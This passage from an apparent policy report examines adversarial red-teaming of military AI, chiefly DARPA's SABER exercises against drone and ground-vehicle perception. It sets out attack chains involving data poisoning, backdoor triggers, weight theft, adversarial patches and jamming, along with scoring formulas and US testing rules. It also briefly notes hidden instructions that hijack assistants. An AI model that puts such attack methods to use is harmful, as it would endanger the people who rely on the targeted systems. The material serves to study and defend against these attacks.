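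These protections may fail together. *CDUPatch* showed that a single patch can sometimes mislead both a visible and an infrared camera. The supervisor also needs a working radio link. According to DARPA, developers are adding AI to the kind of drone in SABER's second exercise so that it can keep operating without direct human control when an enemy interferes electronically. An enemy may therefore jam the link to cut off the supervisor just before showing the drone the pattern, which puts the final figure back up to 0.7. Testing the jammer and the pattern separately would miss this combined effect.

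Repeated attempts also share steps. If the enemy puts the pattern on three trucks, the formula for independent attempts gives a 42 per cent chance that at least one affects the mission. But the red team steals the weights only once, and if the theft fails, all three attempts fail. Assuming the later steps are independent from truck to truck, the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.664³), or about 35 per cent, where 0.664 is the chance that the attempt with any one truck fails even after the theft succeeds.

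### Eight points of attack

The chain above used only two of the ways into a drone's AI. On its slides for bidders, DARPA marks eight on a diagram of the whole pipeline, which runs from the sensors through data storage and training to the model on the deployed drone. The slides don't specify measurements, but each point suggests some:

1. The environment during data collection. The attacker changes the scene so that the sensors gather misleading training data. A tester would count how many of the staged scenes get past the developers' checks and compare the retrained model with the old one. DARPA doesn't guarantee that the blue team will train on poisoned data, so the attack may never reach the model.
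2. The sensors. The attacker interferes with a camera or other sensor directly. The tester would compare its readings with those of an undisturbed sensor, and record the range of the interference and how quickly the sensor recovers.
3. The feed from the sensors to the data store. The attacker corrupts recordings on the way. The tester would measure the share that the system's automatic checks reject.
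4. The database. An intruder adds or relabels records. The tester would record how long it took to get in, how many records the intruder changed before anyone noticed, and how well any trigger worked after retraining.
5. The model. An intruder alters the weights or swaps the file. The tester would find out whether the checks on a new model reject it, and whether its score on ordinary images gives it away.
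6. The feed to the deployed model. The attacker delays, drops or corrupts incoming data. The tester would measure the delay, the frame rate and the number of objects the model misses as a result.
7. The model's responses. The attacker probes the model to copy it or to recover its training data. Besides the copy's agreement with the original, the tester would measure how much the stolen information improves a later attack.
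8. The scene during a mission. The attacker shows the model a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch. The tester would compare it with an ordinary pattern of the same size, then record what happened to the mission.

An attack chain often joins several of these points. A red team might plant a backdoor through the database at point 4 and show the trigger at point 8. If the drone then behaves normally, the testers need the measurements from point 4 to tell whether the developers' checks removed the poisoned records or the camera failed to pick up the trigger.

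*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) shows that different attacks can affect different measurements. The researchers attacked two small research vehicles that follow a road by camera, in 13-second runs with the attack starting after five seconds. Projecting false lane lines onto the road changed the steering a lot but hardly changed the computer's workload. Delaying or dropping data lowered the frame rate but changed the steering very little. Nguyen and colleagues call these patterns fingerprints and suggest that a monitoring system could use them to identify the attack under way.

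One of the fingerprints may come partly from the way Nguyen and colleagues ran the test. Projected gradient descent, the many-step attack on pixels, changed the steering, increased the processing time and lowered the frame rate. But they ran the attack inside the vehicle's own software and recalculated it as new frames came in, which used some of the vehicle's computing time. A printed pattern that an enemy had computed elsewhere wouldn't add that load. They also assumed that the attacker had already broken in and knew everything about the model. The test therefore covered the later steps of an attack chain and didn't measure the chance of gaining access.

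### Which attacks count

DARPA sets out SABER's scope rule, that an attack may use any route but must affect the AI, as a grid of routes and effects, shown here with examples:

| Route | Effect on the AI | Effect on ordinary components only |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber or electronic | In scope: an intruder alters the weights so that a vehicle steers wrongly | Out of scope: an intruder seizes the steering directly |
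| AI-informed | In scope: a computed pattern makes a detector miss a truck | Out of scope: an AI tool helps someone break into an ordinary server |

Stealing weights over a network also counts if the red team uses them to improve a later attack on the AI. Tampering with the software the model runs in counts too, but an ordinary cyber attack on the blue team's command-and-control computers doesn't.

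One of Nguyen and colleagues' attacks shows the reason for the rule. They intercepted the model's steering command and substituted their own. The vehicle went badly off course even though the model had interpreted the road correctly, so a more robust model would not have helped. If SABER counted such attacks, a sensible red team would use the easiest one every time, and the exercise would show that the vehicle had poor network security without revealing anything about its AI.

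But an enemy has no reason to follow the rule. A vehicle could do well against every in-scope attack and still be easy to hijack through its steering, so whoever decides whether to field it also needs the result of an ordinary cyber test. The two tests should cover the same version of the vehicle, because a software update that fixes a fault in one part may expose the other to attack.

The AI and cyber tests could both miss some attacks. One bidder asked about an input that the AI handles correctly but that leads to output causing a cyber effect in ordinary software further along. DARPA replied that it didn't care about creating cyber effects. Another asked about output that is still correct but stops the system from working because of a weakness in later code, and DARPA accepted this as long as it had the intended operational effect. These answers are hard to reconcile. Without a clear agreement,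 the AI testers and the cyber testers could each assume that the other team was covering such cases.

### What an integrated toolkit has to do

A red team that can attack eight points in several different ways needs software to organise the work. One SABER contractor is to build a toolkit from the techniques the others develop, which will take very different forms. A roof pattern is an image with printing instructions, a network intrusion is a program, and electronic interference is a set of signal settings. To combine them, the toolkit would need a standard description of each technique, covering the access it requires, the part of the pipeline it affects, and its likely cost and preparation time.

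The toolkit also has to adapt an attack to the place and the route, because DARPA wants attacks to lose as little strength as possible on their way to the AI. For a roof pattern, the toolkit must account for the colours the printer can produce, the drone's expected height and the likely weather. DARPA also expects the red team to know little about the target at first, so the toolkit must use new information as it arrives. If the team starts with a pattern computed on a public model and later steals the target model's weights, the toolkit should use them to compute a better pattern.

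Eventually, DARPA wants an AI agent that takes a description of the system under test and recommends which techniques to try, instead of leaving the choice to chance. This is harder than ranking attacks by success rate. Take a roof pattern computed on a public model. It needs no intrusion, so access is 1.0, but it is less well suited to the drone's camera and detector:

```
1.0 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168
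```

If stealing the weights takes three weeks and the public-model pattern takes two days, the agent should probably recommend that pattern first. But the blue team could stop the theft by securing one computer, which would do nothing against the other attack, so a thorough test would include both.

An agent that learns from earlier exercises might also keep recommending whatever worked on the last vehicle. The testers could reserve some runs, perhaps one in five, for techniques it ranks low or has no data on. Otherwise they might not discover if its rankings were wrong.

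The agent is still a goal. Kitware says its framework will combine physical attacks with adversarial AI and trace the effects from sensor data to the system's actions, but its May 2026 announcement contains no results.

### Is AI red-teaming a branch of cyber red-teaming?

A combined test brings together people who usually work apart. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, think these people should belong to one profession. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, they call AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming. They point to a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported exploiting ordinary software or making the preparations that cyber teams make with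 the system's owner. Published papers may leave out some of what the teams do, but the split is striking because an attacker will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit.

Sinha and colleagues think AI testers could borrow two practices. The first is to agree on *rules of engagement* with the system's owner before the test. These rules define the test's scope, limits and legal protections, and who will be told about the flaws. In a combined field test, the rules might list the radio frequencies the red team may jam, the networks it must leave alone and the person who can stop the exercise.

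The second is to imitate a realistic adversary, with particular goals, resources and methods. The 0.5 chance of stealing the weights might be right for a state intelligence service but far too high for a poorly equipped militia. A chain's overall probability therefore means little unless the testers state which adversary they assumed.

Cyber testers also have better tools than AI testers. They can use maintained collections of many programs, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, whereas Sinha and colleagues describe most open-source AI red-teaming tools as research code that concentrates on the model and doesn't cover the software around it. SABER's toolkit is an attempt to fill a similar gap.

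Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, whereas over a decade of research on adversarial examples has made little progress on robustness. They answer that cyber security also has flaws that cannot be patched, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and that its usual response of adding several layers of defence also suits AI. They also discuss critics who fear that forcing AI testing into the habits of cyber security would hold back a fast-changing field.

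*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) proposes a broader exercise than either kind of attack test. It traces the term "red-teaming" to a Prussian war game, adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and it treats red-teaming as a way for an organisation to question its own assumptions. The proposed exercise covers seven stages in a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and examines the model, the whole system, and the interactions between the technology, the organisation and its surroundings. At the first stage, the team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The paper argues that companies miss the purpose of red-teaming if they test only what they have already built.

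Both papers criticise the concentration on models and argue that AI testers should learn from cyber security. But Majumdar and colleagues warn that cyber methods may not transfer fully, partly because AI systems behave probabilistically. This is a serious problem for a field test. A software exploit that works once will often work again on the same version, so one demonstration can be enough for a cyber team. A roof pattern might work on three flights out of ten, so the testers would learn very little from one flight. Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests under varied conditions, which deals with part of the objection, but those tests take many more runs than a cyber team is used to.

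Neither paper reports a trial comparing a joint team with separate ones. For a drone that has already been built, the Software Engineering Institute's approach seems the better guide, because the testers need an opponent, permission to attack and a measurable result. It helps less with earlier design decisions. If the designers chose to let the drone retrain on battlefield photographs, a red team on the test range can show that an enemy could poison those photographs, but by then it is too late to ask whether the drone needed to retrain at all.

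## Where adversarial testing comes before a system is fielded

A red team that first examines a system on the test range is starting late. By then the engineers have chosen the detector, the contractor has collected the photographs for it, and the programme manager has promised a delivery date. If the team then shows that a printed pattern can hide trucks from a drone, for example, there may no longer be an inexpensive way to fix the problem.

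US cyber testers try to avoid this by testing throughout a system's development. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020), first published in 2015, divides the work into six phases. In March 2025 DARPA compared these phases with what testers were then doing for AI security, and started SABER partly to fill the gaps.

| Phase of cyber testing | Who does it | Evidence it yields | AI equivalent in 2025, according to DARPA |
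|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Government and contractor testers, with the engineers | What the system has to withstand, in a form testers can measure | Conceptual work only |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | Government and contractor test teams | The routes an attacker could take and what each could do to the mission | Conceptual work only |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Testers working openly with the designers | Faults to repair, then retests of the repairs | Isolated tests |
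| 4. Adversarial developmental testing | A joint contractor and government attack team | Whether critical functions survive an attack during development | None |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | The armed service's operational test agency | Weaknesses in conditions of use, which also serve as reconnaissance for phase 6 | None |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | The operational test agency, with a red team | What a realistic attack does to the missions of a trained unit | None |

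The results of phases 3 and 4 go mainly to the engineers and the programme manager, who can still change the design. Phases 5 and 6, the last two, inform the officials who decide whether to buy and field the system. In 2018 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, directed the services' test agencies to carry out both on every acquisition programme. The Navy still does so, and the *Cyber Handbook* (2025) from its operational test command, OPTEVFOR, lists both under test execution.

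In phase 1, the requirement that the drone's detector "must resist deception" might become a requirement to find 80 per cent (an invented figure) of trucks when each carries a one-metre pattern computed without access to the weights. In phase 2, the team would list the routes to the detector, including the photograph store, the camera and the public model the developers started from. The developers would hand over the weights in phase 3 and fix what the testers found, and a red team would attack the prototype in phase 4. In phase 5, testers would catalogue the remaining weaknesses with the unit's help. In phase 6, the red team would face a crew who could notice something odd, switch to another sensor or fly a second pass.

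The order matters because each phase reduces the work needed in the next. If the earlier phases are skipped, the red team in phase 6 may use its few days on the range to find faults that a developer could have found without it.

Testers should also repeat phases 1 and 2 whenever the design, the threat or the place of use changes significantly, and they should keep reassessing the system after fielding, since a weakness that posed little risk one year can become serious the next. This is demanding for AI because a detector retrained on new photographs may fail against a pattern that the old one resisted, even though the drone's wiring and code are unchanged.

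DARPA also said in 2025 that no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying and employing an AI red team, and that none had a test ground where such a team could combine physical, cyber and digital attacks. By then, a binding requirement to test with counter-AI techniques had existed on paper for three months.

### What the guidebook recommends

According to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cyber security, instructions and manuals set requirements for American programmes, and guidebooks explain how to meet them. Programme managers can ignore a guidebook without breaking a rule, though doing so may be unwise.

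The main guidebook on AI is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). Its most useful advice on adversarial attack is that testers should measure average and worst-case performance separately, with different methods.

Testers usually measure average performance with a designed experiment. They might fly the drone at 20, 40 and 60 metres, with three camera angles, in sun and in shade, which makes 18 combinations. They then estimate performance between those points, assuming it changes smoothly. This works for many physical systems, and engineers can often use physics to predict where it won't, as with aircraft near the speed of sound. They have no comparable theory for predicting where a neural network will fail. The detector might find the truck in all 18 combinations but miss it at 47 metres from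 one angle.

To find such failures, the guidebook recommends *sequential red-teaming*, in which each result determines the next test. Suppose the detector's confidence is 0.92 at 40 metres and 0.81 at 50 (again invented). The tester tries 47 metres, gets 0.55, and searches around that point until the detector misses the truck. Software can run thousands of such steps in simulation, but if the simulation is inaccurate, the search will find the simulation's weaknesses rather than the detector's. The guidebook notes that the available tools all assume an accredited simulation.

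The guidebook also calls for testers to check that training data hasn't been poisoned and to use *data cards*, documents in which developers record where their data came from and what they did to it. A tester can use a card to find a doubtful source, but the card won't show poison that the developer never noticed, such as the yellow squares in the earlier example.

Some designers protect a system with *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor watches the main model and switches to a simpler, more dependable one when the main model's answer seems unreliable. Testers then have to check the monitor, the switching and the back-up as well as the main model. Suppose an attack fools the main model on 80 passes out of 100, the monitor catches 60 of those, and the back-up finds the truck on 45 of the 60. The whole system misses the truck on 35 passes, but a test of the main model alone would count 80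 misses. The enemy could also attack the monitor itself, with a pattern that triggers it needlessly and keeps the drone on its weaker model.

The guidebook leaves much of AI security to other documents. It defers cyber risks specific to AI to a forthcoming edition of the cyber guidebook, and fuller treatment of generative AI to a later release. The Department of Defense (2025) issued a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September.

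### What the rules require

A 2023 National Academies study for the US Air Force found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. The department has since written a good deal of policy.

The most direct requirement is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing began as shooting at vehicles to see whether they survived, but the department now also uses it to test survivability against other threats, including cyber attack. For AI, live-fire testing must "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction."

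The requirement doesn't specify an access level, number of attempts or pass mark, so a team that tried one weak attack of each kind could claim to have met it. The glossary also defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with the help of AI, so a programme might comply without anyone trying to copy its model.

Other parts of the manual are stronger. Operational testers must hold back a separate set of test data that the developers never see. Programme managers must give the testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The test organisations are to help write contracts that provide access to the trained weights, because a supplier may refuse to hand them over once the contract is signed, and the government can't run a white-box test without them. Test plans must also account for malicious data poisoning.

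The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's detector does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The department's most specific rule on counter-AI testing therefore does not cover a language model that drafts battle plans.

The cyber rules apply more widely. This year the department, which has called itself the Department of War since late 2025, replaced advice with requirements in several places. Its manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since 25 February, covers all its systems, including prototypes and urgent purchases. The manual describes a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting.

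Several of its rules would make it harder to hide an AI system's weaknesses during testing. The test team must be independent of the developers. It may not leave out a component or change the plan just because the component is known to fail, so a programme could not exempt a detector that a roof pattern can fool. The team must record every departure from the plan, and the government must finish verifying repairs before the final review that clears the system for operational testing.

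Under the manual, when the contractor delivers a product, the test team also recommends whether to accept it or send it back for repair, and the programme manager decides. The results also go to the *authorising official*, who decides whether the system may connect to military networks, and deficiencies go into a tracking database. The testers can't stop a programme themselves. A programme manager with a delivery date to meet can accept the risk, but others will have a record of it.

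The cyber manual, though, says little about AI. In a table of possible attack targets, it tells planners to "consider" poisoned training data, poisoned model parameters, altered analytics and model extraction. The table doesn't name evasion, so a cyber team could reasonably leave testing of roof patterns to somebody else. The operational manual does name evasion, but operational testing comes later, when repairs cost more.

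A 2023 directive requires senior officials to conduct two additional reviews of autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. At the first review, they must verify that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary.

All of these are the department's own rules. Congress has legislated mainly on broader obligations, such as operational testing of major weapon programmes before full production and realistic survivability testing of certain systems. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, gave the department 180 days to write a policy on the security of its AI systems, covering threats such as model tampering, extraction and prompt injection, but it lets the department decide how hard testers should attack.

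### The pressure for speed in 2026

The difference between statutes and departmental rules became more important on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary, signed a new AI strategy. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

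On a plain reading, the board could not cancel the survivability testing that Congress requires, but it could waive the instruction to include counter-AI techniques, because that appears only in a manual. The board comes under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, who also approved the new cyber manual six weeks after the strategy. One office can therefore write the requirement for cyber developmental testing and waive it. Michael's staff may understand better than anyone which tests a programme can safely skip, but nobody outside the office would necessarily check their judgement.

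The usual outside check is DOT&E, which oversees operational testing and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. The services' own agencies still run the tests, but the cut left fewer people to notice when a test is too easy.

The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial frontier models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this ability a "primary procurement criterion".

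#### The case for moving quickly

There is a serious argument for fielding systems quickly. If a full test takes six months and a supplier releases a new version every two, the testers' report will describe a model three versions old. Meanwhile, soldiers will have used a worse system, and an enemy who tests less may have fielded a better one. The strategy is to give operators the systems, gather feedback within days and release updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Frequent updates can also improve security, because an attack computed on one version of a model may fail on the next.

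Recent operations have strengthened the confidence behind this view. In May, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee, in testimony about the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, that Operation Epic Fury was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare. He saw the remaining question as how to extend it to more than three million users.

Success in an operation is better evidence than a laboratory score that a system is useful. It supports claims of security less strongly. Unless the enemy tried to poison the data or deceive the models, the operation was another, higher-stakes test of average performance.

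Testers could also save some time without dropping any tests. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the Pentagon should revise its test safety policies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failed test of an uncrewed vehicle doesn't endanger lives the way a failed crewed test might. A red team that is allowed to crash a cheap drone can try more attacks in a week than one that has to protect a pilot.

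#### The case against shortened testing

The strategy states its trade-off in one sentence: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Whether that is true depends on the system. Let B be the benefit of having a system one month earlier. Let q be the chance that another month of testing would find, and lead someone to repair, a flaw that an enemy would otherwise have used, and let H be the harm from that use. The extra month is worth it when:

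```
q × H > B
```

H is small for an assistant that drafts travel orders, so the strategy is probably right there. For a model that recommends targets, H could be many lives, and even a small q would justify the wait, so a single rule will be wrong for one of the two systems. Nobody can measure q precisely, but a programme that has never attacked its system has no basis for assuming q is low.

Another weakness of the 30-day target is that the 30 days start at public release, so an enemy can begin querying the same model on the same day as the Pentagon's testers. If the developer publishes the weights, the enemy also has white-box access. The military version may have different instructions and filters, which would stop some attacks, but hijacking attacks developed on one model have often worked on others.

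The strategy's own measures may not reveal the damage either. The strategy directs officials to judge AI projects by speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission, and to base future funding mainly on the last two. Usage could remain high even if someone had secretly hijacked an assistant. Mission effect is a better measure, but staff may not connect a poor decision with an instruction hidden in a document two months earlier.

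Calling all testing a barrier also hides the fact that only some of it is slow. Repeating a library of known attacks on a new model can take only hours, and the evaluation harness the Defense Innovation Unit has sought could make that routine. Designing new attacks for the model and testing the whole system with its users take longer. A sensible compromise would be to release a new model quickly for low-risk work, with few permissions, and to keep it away from weapons and live operational plans until a red team had finished. The strategy doesn't forbid this, but it puts the burden of justifying the delay on whoever asks for it.

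### Britain, NATO and AUKUS

Britain has similar aims but a different approach. The Ministry of Defence's main rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936 on dependable AI, came out in November 2024. It directs the ministry's own staff and makes named senior officers responsible for how their parts of the organisation develop and use AI. It emphasises responsibility and assurance throughout a system's life, so it is clearer than the American cyber phases about who is to blame if nobody tested for attack. The American phases are a sequence of test activities and define more clearly what that testing should involve.

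NATO works mostly on common standards because it can't decide whether a member fields a weapon. Its members agreed on principles for responsible military AI in 2021, including reliability and governability, and in its revised AI strategy of July 2024 NATO called for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI. Common standards would help most where members exchange data. If one country's poisoned detector feeds false tracks into a shared picture, its allies will act on them even if they tested their own models carefully.

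The closest allied precedent for a combined field test is TORVICE, a trial held in South Australia in late 2023 under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Testers used electronic warfare, lasers and interference with positioning signals to attack robotic ground vehicles as they carried out military tasks. The three governments reported that the trial had identified vulnerabilities in autonomous systems, but their public announcements gave no failure rates or comparison with runs without attacks.

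TORVICE shows that allies can organise such a test, even though sharing a range and radio frequencies is hard. It is less informative about AI, because a vehicle that stops when it loses its position may have an ordinary navigation problem that any remote-controlled vehicle would share. To attribute the failure to the AI, the testers would have to record the model's inputs and outputs, and preferably run a vehicle without AI through the same interference.

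Allies who want to test together need a shared range, and the red team needs some access to the other country's system, even if only to its inputs and outputs. Both sides also need the same definition of a successful attack. Otherwise, one may count a brief drop in the system's confidence while the other counts only a failed mission. They should also share records of individual runs, because one country's average results can't show whether the attack failed in the conditions that matter to another.

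Each of these is sensitive. Anyone with a working attack on an ally's drone can use it against that drone, and it may also work against other drones built on the same public model. A country that reports its own weakness could therefore expose a third party's. Allies could begin with a less sensitive arrangement, in which each country runs its own attacks against a shared unclassified model and reveals how they work only if they succeed. They would learn less about their real systems, but they could find out whether their methods and scores agree before risking any secrets.

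### The argument from the law of war

The case for adversarial testing is partly legal. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

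The law prohibits attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military objective. Whether an AI-enabled weapon can be directed this way depends on how reliably it tells a military truck from a bus in the conditions where commanders will use it, which include an enemy who wants it to fail. A reviewer who has seen only test results from undisturbed conditions, with no red team, therefore lacks some of the facts needed for the decision.

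One objection is that enemies have always used camouflage, decoys and jamming, and nobody considers a guided missile unlawful because an enemy can jam it. Legal reviewers ordinarily judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. If the enemy causes the error, it may bear much of the responsibility.

This objection works well against a broad version of the argument, but less well when an attack turns the weapon towards civilians. A roof pattern that makes the drone miss a truck is a military problem for the drone's owners. But if an enemy can make it label buses as trucks, and the owners could have discovered this with a few weeks of testing, "expected use" looks like a poor excuse for not checking. Commanders must also take feasible precautions in an attack, and they can hardly decide when to distrust the drone's identifications if nobody has told them what makes it fail.

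The law therefore gives stronger support to testing for attacks that could redirect force than to testing for every possible loss of performance. It doesn't prescribe the six phases or an acceptable attack success rate, and a lawyer can't derive either from Article 36. It also doesn't settle how much retraining makes a reviewed weapon a new one, but if retraining changes the model's errors, the evidence the reviewer saw may no longer describe the model.

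The 2023 American directive on autonomous weapons allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive its senior reviews for urgent military need, but not the legal review. If officials shorten the testing as well, the lawyers will still have to decide, but with less evidence about what an enemy could make the weapon do.

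## How DARPA's SABER exercises are run and scored

With SABER, DARPA is trying to produce some of this evidence by attacking autonomous vehicles in realistic conditions. It has two exercises, the first on a ground vehicle and the second on a drone that flies on rotors. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each. The public details come mostly from documents that DARPA wrote for bidders in March 2025. DARPA later moved the deadline for proposals from 6 May to 3 June, and it may have changed other terms.

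### Who attacks and who measures

DARPA divides the participants into three technical teams, the first of which has two parts:

| Team | Members | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Several contractors | Develop individual attack techniques |
| 1.2 | One contractor | Combine the techniques into a toolkit |
| 2 | Groups already developing such systems for DARPA or other agencies | Supply the vehicles and their AI, and support the experiments |
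| 3 | Government experts, national laboratories and publicly funded research centres | Plan the exercises, carry out the attacks and measure the results |

Team 2 is the blue team, and Teams 1 and 3 together form the red team. The contractors attend the experiments and help adjust their tools on the spot, but the government team leads on tactics and uses the finished toolkit.

The government team therefore measures the success of its own attacks. This matters more for judgements, such as which runs to count and how to turn days and dollars into a score, than for a vehicle's speed, which anyone can check against the logs. An outside body could address this by checking a sample of the runs. DARPA hopes to pass its methods on to several organisations, including DOT&E and US Cyber Command, both of which would have reason to want reliable figures.

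### Two nine-month exercises

The programme begins with four months of preparation. The ground exercise runs from month 5 to month 13 and the drone exercise from month 14 to month 22, leaving two months for writing up. Each exercise has four experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools and tactics, and the result becomes the baseline. In the other three, it also uses what the contractors have developed.

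| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Place named for bidders' travel budgets | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |
| Blue team's task | Cross difficult terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| What the red team tries to lower | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) | Cameras, perhaps thermal |
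| Direction of approach | Predictable paths | Any direction |

To slow the ground vehicle, the red team has to mislead the AI that interprets the vehicle's surroundings. For example, a printed panel beside a track might make smooth gravel look like boulders. The perception software would then mark the gravel as impassable on its three-dimensional map, the planning software would choose a longer route, and the vehicle would reach its goal later. This attack is within SABER's scope because it works through the AI and does not tamper with the steering.

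DARPA argues that the two systems differ enough that tactics developed on them will apply to new battlefield systems. That seems reasonable for a tactic that works on both, but the systems differ in so many ways that it will be hard to explain why a tactic works on only one. If the panel slows the ground vehicle but doesn't affect the drone, the reason could be the drone's height, its sensors or its freedom of movement. The testers could narrow down the cause by flying the drone along a low, fixed route on some runs.

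DARPA plans to vary the red team's access from white-box to hidden-box, so the order of the runs matters. If the team did all the hidden-box runs in month 1 and all the white-box runs in month 9, nobody could tell whether the extra access or the new tools had improved the attacks. Ideally, the team would try the same attack at several access levels in the same week.

The red team may learn from one run to the next, but it will have no back-and-forth with the blue team during the assessments. DARPA will also experiment with how stealthy the attacks are. Stealth could greatly change a result, because a crew that notices a strange panel can drive around it or remove it.

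Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, told SIGNAL Media that SABER leaves out generative models because industry is already red-teaming them but is paying little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. SABER also leaves out work on defences, which simplifies the scoring because the target should stay much the same while the attacks improve. But if the blue team uses the red team's feedback to fix a fault between months 3 and 6, the red team's score may fall. Each result should therefore identify the software version the red team attacked.

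### The likely ground vehicle

DARPA hasn't named the ground vehicle. It may well run software from another DARPA programme, Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), which began in 2021. *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026) describes this software as a collection of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road, without GPS or a route mapped in advance.

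The evidence for RACER is circumstantial. One bidder asked whether attackers would have to defeat all the sensors on RACER at once, and DARPA answered without confirming or correcting the name. The blue team comes from existing government research, which is consistent with RACER. So is the Seattle location, because Overland AI (2026), a company that grew out of RACER research at the University of Washington, is based there. But the bidder mentioned only colour cameras and lidar on RACER, and DARPA expects SABER's ground vehicle to also have thermal, GPS and radar sensors.

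If RACER is the target, two of its features would affect the test. First, it predicts what lies beyond the ground it can see and becomes more cautious when uncertain. DARPA compares this to a driver who expects the road to continue over a hill but slows down on seeing traffic cones. An attacker might therefore slow the vehicle just by making it uncertain, which should be easier than making it mistake a ditch for a road. SABER would count the slowdown as damage, even though the vehicle had responded sensibly to confusing evidence.

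The second feature is quick retraining. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, says retraining a model for new terrain used to take weeks and can now take a day. A red team could therefore poison some training data early in a week-long experiment and attack the retrained vehicle before the week ended. Quick retraining also gives developers less time to inspect new data.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which four RACER vehicles searched for a simulated enemy. The vehicles drove and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve any shot. An attack that made the vehicles overlook the enemy without slowing them down would not affect SABER's main measure for the ground vehicle. DARPA told bidders to assume that each system would operate independently, although it might experiment with groups. SABER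 may therefore not show whether deceiving the lead vehicle would also mislead those behind it.

Armies already train with related machines. Overland AI reports that two of its vehicles worked alongside American soldiers in Morocco from 20 April to 8 May 2026. While one vehicle cleared a wire obstacle, the other covered it by firing a remotely operated weapon. In its announcement, the company mentions ditches, berms and minefields but no attempt to fool the vehicles' AI.

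### How the score works

DARPA will judge the red team by a score called AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

```
ARTE = 1 / ( wP × P + wT × T + wC × C )
```

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. It is 1 if the attack has no effect and 0 if the attack stops the system completely. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The weights wP, wT and wC set how much each part counts and add up to 1. The score rises as the sum in brackets falls, so the red team can improve its score by doing more damage, working faster or spending less.

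Suppose a vehicle normally averages 6 metres per second but only 3 under attack, so P is 0.5. The attack took four days on a scale that runs up to ten, and cost $30,000 on a scale that runs up to $100,000, so T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. If the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 (all these figures are invented), the score is:

```
0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.44
ARTE = 1 / 0.44 = 2.27
```

DARPA wants the score to be 10 per cent above the baseline in month 3, 20 per cent above it in month 6 and 40 per cent above it in month 9. The slides for bidders call the 20 per cent target a "metric" and the other two "goals". If the attack above were the baseline, the red team could reach each target in either of these ways:

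| Target | Score needed | By damage alone: lower P to | By speed and economy alone: lower T and C to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 each |
| 20% | 2.73 | 0.38 | 0.17 each |
| 40% | 3.18 | 0.29 | 0.04 each |

The team could reach the 20 per cent target by reducing both T and C to one sixth, without doing any more damage to the vehicle's performance than before. It could even reach the 40 per cent target this way, but the attack would have to take almost no time and cost almost nothing.

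The scales for T and C can also change the score. DARPA will decide how to convert time and cost once it has the results of each baseline experiment. If it set the top of the time scale at 10 days and later moved it to 20, the same four-day attack would have a T of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Its score would rise from 2.27 to 2.50, which meets the first target even though the attack hasn't improved. The scales therefore have to stay fixed throughout an exercise, and scores from exercises with different scales aren't comparable.

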